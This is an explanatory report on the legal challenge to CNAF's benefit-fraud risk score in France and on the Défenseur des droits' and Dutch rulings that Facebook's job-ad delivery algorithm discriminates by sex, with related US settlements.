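The associations also rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. This article restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision. The associations argue that this also applies to CNAF's score. CNAF replies that its staff decide whether to open a check, that inspectors do not see the scores directly, and that 37% of households scoring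 above 0.9 went unchecked for a year. Those facts support CNAF's position, but its own ethics working group saw a real risk that judges would treat the score as decisive.

Finally, the associations argue that the score is disproportionate because it processes intimate data about millions of people to find overpayments, most of which may involve no intention to cheat. CNAF says the purpose is to fight fraud. Toubon had drawn the same distinction between fraud and error in 2017. The model is designed to predict the size and length of overpayments, which supports the associations' reading.

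### What the Défenseur concluded, and how the associations use it

The Défenseur sent its observations, decision 2025-177, to the court on 3 October 2025. It concluded that the associations had presented enough evidence of indirect discrimination to shift the burden of proof to CNAF. It wrote that the court could not require the associations to show the exact effects of a program they had no means of obtaining.

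The Défenseur considered that CNAF had not met that burden because it had not supplied enough information to show that checking protected groups more often was a necessary and appropriate way to manage public money and fight fraud. The Défenseur therefore concluded that CNAF had "not demonstrated the absence of indirect discrimination".

The associations have sometimes described that conclusion as broader than it is. La Quadrature du Net announced in January 2026 that the Défenseur had confirmed "serious discrimination at the heart of the algorithm". In the December brief, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh wrote that the Défenseur thought CNAF had failed to show a legitimate aim. But in the passage he quotes at the start of the same brief, the Défenseur calls CNAF's aims legitimate and faults only its proof that over-checking is necessary and appropriate. CNAF could in principle answer that objection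 with better evidence.

The associations cite the Défenseur more carefully elsewhere, on the burden of proof and on their lack of access to the code. They also quote its view that a check causes worry, intrudes on private life and can stigmatise people, to rebut CNAF's claim that opening a check only obliges the household to answer questions. Their exhibits include the 2020 joint statement on algorithms by the Défenseur and the CNIL.

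The associations do not cite the Défenseur in either brief to support the claim of direct discrimination. In the passages they quote, the Défenseur accepts that checking recipients is legitimate and does not call for a ban. The associations go further on both points, but they do not criticise the Défenseur in the two briefs or the January announcement.

### The case for targeted checks

CNAF argues that a model predicting large overpayments will select more low-income households than well-off ones because of how benefits work. Many benefits depend on income and family situation, so errors are more likely when either changes, and a household that receives little can only be overpaid a little. The ethics working group said this was unavoidable unless files were chosen at random. CNAF also says that the score selects fewer households with no income, and that choosing at random or by the largest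 payments would shift the burden of checks to other people.

Random checks would also burden the people checked. If 18% of files contain a long overpayment, about four out of five random checks would find none, and each of those could still bring an inspector into someone's home. CNAF can also point out that the score triggered only about 160,000 checks in 2024, among 13.8 million households. It planned to extend the minimum interval between two checks of the same household from 12 or 18 months to 24.

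The working group expected CNAF to check more files, which would make single parents a smaller proportion of those selected. It estimated their share at around 50% if offices checked 138,000 households, and 40% to 43% if they checked 690,000. But the number of single parents checked would rise from about 69,000 to more than 270,000.

CNAF's main difficulty is showing that this model is necessary. The model targets overpayments above €600, and the working group asked what would happen if the threshold were €1,000. CNAF could not say, because finding out would require building a new model, which according to the minutes would be a disproportionate amount of work. It is hard for CNAF to prove that no less discriminatory method would work when it has not tested such an obvious variation. The associations suggest two other methods, random checks or criteria that people design around known patterns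 of serious fraud.

CNAF also told the court that a study by its own statisticians was neither reliable nor significant. The associations reply that the study covered every recipient household in 2024, so sampling error cannot explain the differences. That seems right, although the study alone cannot show whether the differences are justified.

Some deputies proposed an amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, under which offices would select people at random for checks and ignore their family situation, income and benefits, unless there were specific signs of fraud.

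### The published code and the wait for a judgment

On 15 January 2026, CNAF published the code of the 2025 model with a note explaining its variables. This allowed outsiders to calculate the weight of each characteristic in the version in use. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, CNAF still argued for secrecy about the code in a new defence brief five days later, and did not mention that it had published the new version.

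CNAF's reasons for publishing are unclear. Its ethics working group had recommended in November that it explain the model openly, to reduce suspicion and allow an informed debate. The lawsuit and three years of requests from La Quadrature du Net had also increased the pressure to publish. The Défenseur's observations came three months before the release, but there is no direct evidence that they caused it.

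The dispute continued after the publication. On 28 January La Quadrature du Net asked for the 2018 model, which was in use when CNAF refused to abandon the score. Two days later the associations asked the court, if it rejected their other arguments, to end the scoring from January 2026 because of the new model. They also want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose ruling would apply across the Union.

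In an April 2026 report on benefit fraud, the Défenseur des droits (2026) criticised the over-checking of certain groups and called the justification for it approximate. It also found that benefit bodies had been late in telling people about their use of algorithms, and that some had given incomplete information.

In November 2026, La Quadrature du Net (2026) sued over the rules that let police ask benefit offices to check someone, regardless of that person's risk score. It says these requests lead to several thousand checks a year and particularly target young people from ethnic minorities and residents of poor neighbourhoods. If it is right, banning the score would leave in place another discriminatory way of choosing whom to check.

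The associations had expected a hearing on the score in spring 2026. No judgment had appeared by early December, and case 498440 is still pending.

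## The 2025 finding against Facebook's job advertising

On 10 October 2025, the Défenseur des droits concluded that Facebook's system for job advertising discriminates indirectly by sex. It relied largely on tests that campaigners ran in France in 2023. Testing the system was much easier than obtaining CNAF's code, which La Quadrature du Net spent years trying to do, because anyone can buy an advertisement and see what share of its audience was male or female.

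### How an advertisement with no gender targeting reaches mostly one sex

An advertiser on Facebook sets limits on the audience, such as country and age, and picks a goal for the campaign. Facebook's software then selects who within those limits sees the advertisement. If the goal is visits to a website, the software favours the people it predicts are most likely to click.

A small difference in those predictions can produce a lopsided audience. Suppose the software predicts that every man has a 1.2% chance of clicking on an ad for a mechanic's job and every woman a 1% chance. If it always picks the people most likely to click, it will show the ad only to men, although women would have clicked almost as often. Real predictions vary from person to person, so some women will still see the ad. But a woman who would make a good mechanic can miss it because of how other women have behaved.

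The software could produce this effect without data on anyone's sex, since interests and browsing habits can reveal it indirectly. But Meta acknowledged at a hearing in the Netherlands that its algorithm uses gender, along with age, interests and location, according to Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann. She was interviewed in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, from October 2026.

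### The Global Witness experiment

Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain, took real vacancies from the recruitment site Indeed and paid to advertise them on Facebook with gender-neutral wording and pictures. According to its *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023), it asked only that the ads be shown to adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. After about a week, it checked who had seen them.

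It ran the test in France, the Netherlands, Ireland, the United Kingdom, India and South Africa. The figures below come from its June 2023 press release, which the website Ekklesia republished, and from the Défenseur des droits' annual report for 2025.

| Place | Job advertised | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| All six countries | Mechanic | 91% men |
| All six countries | Preschool teacher | 79% women |
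| France | Early childhood post | 94% women |
| France | Psychologist | 88% women |
| France | Pilot | 75% or 85% men |
| Netherlands | Receptionist | 97% women |
| Netherlands | Chef | 79% men |

For pilots, the press release said a quarter of viewers were women, while the Défenseur put men at 85%. Neither document explains the difference, but both figures show a strong skew towards men.

Global Witness said it was concerned that the algorithm was worsening society's biases as well as reproducing them. The audience figures cannot show that it made them worse. Most people who work with small children are women, so a fair test would compare the audience with people qualified for the job or likely to want it.

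In an American audit, the computer scientist Aleksandra Korolova and her colleagues compared Facebook advertisements for jobs that need similar qualifications, such as delivering pizza and delivering groceries, and still found differences between the sexes in who saw them. Piotr Sapieżyński, a researcher who was not involved, said in MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) that differences in qualifications could not explain the result.

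Meta's public defence has mostly concerned what advertisers can do. In 2023 it said it restricts targeting for job, housing and credit advertisements, does not let advertisers target them by gender, and makes them visible in a public library. These measures don't address the complaint, which was about the audience the software selects after the advertiser has finished. Facebook came closer to addressing it in 2021, when Global Witness complained to British regulators and the company said it tried to show people the advertisements "they will be most interested in".

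That is a reasonable aim for most advertising, and employers do not want to pay to reach people who will ignore them. Bannor accepted that it can sound logical, but objected that predicting whether someone will click on an advert does not show whether they are suitable for the job.

### The complaint and decision 2025-182

Individual jobseekers were unlikely to bring this case, because they do not know which advertisements Facebook has kept from them. Even people who realise they have suffered discrimination rarely seek outside help. In a 2025 survey by the Défenseur and the International Labour Organization, only 4% of those who said they had faced discrimination while looking for work had gone to an association, the Défenseur, a lawyer, the police or the courts.

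On 12 June 2023, Global Witness and Fondation des Femmes, a French women's rights foundation, took the results to the Défenseur in a complaint that also involved Femmes Ingénieures, an association of women engineers. The campaigners also complained to the CNIL and to the Dutch equality and data protection authorities.

The Défenseur took 28 months to reach decision 2025-182. As in the CNAF case, it started with the burden of proof. It considered the associations' figures, together with published research on algorithmic discrimination, enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination. It found that both sexes were disadvantaged, because each was less likely to see jobs in fields dominated by the other. Women could lose more, because the jobs they did not see might be better paid.

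Meta then had to justify the system, and the Défenseur was not persuaded. The annual report does not include Meta's arguments or the Défenseur's answers to them, so it is hard to judge whether a court would uphold the finding. The obvious defence is that predicting clicks is a necessary and appropriate way to make advertising relevant. A judge would probably want to know how many clicks employers would lose if Facebook showed their job advertisements to a more balanced audience.

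According to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, the decision states that the system treats users "differently because of their gender", which sounds more like direct discrimination. If sex is one of the inputs, as Meta acknowledged in the Dutch case, a claimant could argue that some users miss a job advertisement because they are women. The Défenseur chose the more cautious classification of indirect discrimination, which is easier to prove from audience figures alone but leaves Meta free to argue that the practice is justified.

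The Défenseur recommended that, within three months, the company take any measures needed to ensure that job advertisements are not discriminatory. According to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*, it addressed the recommendation to both Meta Ireland and Facebook France. Including Meta Ireland was important because it manages Facebook's advertising in Europe.

The recommendation let Meta choose the method, which is sensible for a body that does not run the software. But it did not define a fair audience for a pilot's job ad. The audience could be half women or reflect the proportion of women among qualified pilots, and those two standards would require very different corrections.

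### Meta's refusal and what followed

On 4 November 2025, a Meta spokesperson said, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," but gave no reasons. Meta could not ask a court to annul the recommendation, so it could comply, do nothing, or wait for someone to sue.

The three-month deadline passed in January 2026. There is no public record of a formal reply from Meta, an injunction or special report from the Défenseur, a French lawsuit based on the decision, or a change to how Facebook distributes job advertisements in France. There is also no known CNIL decision on the campaigners' other complaint. The annual report, published three months after the deadline, describes the recommendation but mentions no response.

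Meta may have written to the Défenseur privately, or adjusted its software without announcing it. A special report, however, would be public. It would probably add little pressure, because the campaigners and the press had already named Meta in November 2025, even though the annual report refers only to "an online platform".

### The Défenseur's reach over private companies

The Défenseur has more power over a private company during an investigation than after one. It can demand documents and summon people to answer questions. If they refuse to come, it can refer the matter to prosecutors as obstruction, according to Debaets, Palma-Amalric and Schmitz (2026) in *Autorités administratives indépendantes et libertés*, a review of France's independent authorities. But it treats people who refuse to answer a particular question as exercising their right to silence. An executive may therefore have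 to attend an interview, but can decline to explain how an algorithm works.

Another case from 2025 shows how much the institution can learn about private software. The CNIL alerted it to a French platform that pays people small sums for online tasks such as entering data, moderating content and answering surveys. The Défenseur opened an investigation on its own initiative and brought in a research team to analyse the platform's algorithms. In decision 2025-086, it found that the platform discriminated in recruitment based on nationality, place of residence and the location of workers' bank accounts.

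The researchers also found that workers could lose points, and therefore income, because of an opaque system of certification and ratings. The Défenseur concluded that this created a risk of indirect discrimination against people in a particularly vulnerable economic position.

A similar analysis of Facebook could show how much of the skew comes from recorded sex rather than from interests or past clicks. It could also test whether a correction works, which would give the Défenseur a firmer basis for challenging Meta's refusal. The annual report mentions only statistics and studies as evidence in the Facebook case, not an examination of the software.

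### The Dutch ruling

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had reached much the same conclusion eight months before the Défenseur, also based on Global Witness's research. It ruled on 18 February 2025, according to the CNN report *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025). Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, but the institute held that showing job advertisements is a service covered by Dutch equal treatment law, and that Meta Ireland had failed to rebut the presumption of discrimination. The institute found no age discrimination, although the campaigners had also reported differences between age groups.

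The Dutch institute was more specific than the Défenseur about what Meta should do. According to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in…*, a notice from the complainants' law firm, the institute said Meta has a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm reinforces stereotypes and to take measures to neutralise them. Engineers can measure that effect, and an investigator can later check whether Meta monitored and acted on it.

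The institute's rulings are not binding either, and there is no public record that Meta changed its system in response. In an October 2026 interview, Bannor called the ruling a precedent, saying it was the first time a European country had held a large technology company to account under its equal treatment law. The ruling could still be useful in court, because Dutch and French discrimination law both draw on EU law, and two equality bodies have now rejected Meta's position on similar evidence.

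### The American settlements

The American case produced an obligation that a court could enforce, but it concerned housing. The Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its algorithm discriminated by race, sex, disability and other characteristics when distributing housing advertisements. Under the 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to develop a new system to reduce these disparities, subject to court oversight.

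The agreement covered only housing advertisements shown to users in the United States, so it did not directly help French jobseekers. But because Meta agreed to correct the distribution of housing advertisements, it would struggle to argue that correcting job advertisements is technically impossible. It could still argue that the legal standard is different. As MIT Technology Review explained in 2021, US law prohibits any skew in housing advertisements based on protected characteristics, but allows it in job advertisements if it reflects genuine differences in qualifications.

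American jobseekers therefore needed a separate case. In December 2022 Real Women in Trucking, an organisation of female lorry drivers, complained to the federal employment discrimination agency that Facebook steered job advertisements towards people of particular ages and sexes. Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Job Ads Illegally Discriminate, Female Truckers Say* (2022) quotes the group comparing the algorithm to 1960s recruiters who labelled jobs "Male" or "Female". No outcome is publicly known.

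Facebook had already agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, sex or postcode after civil rights groups sued it in the United States. It later extended the change from the United States to Canada and the European Union, according to Anadolu Ajansı. An employer in France can therefore no longer tell Facebook to show a vacancy only to men. But Facebook still showed Global Witness's 2023 advertisement for a pilot mostly to men, although Global Witness had given no such instruction.
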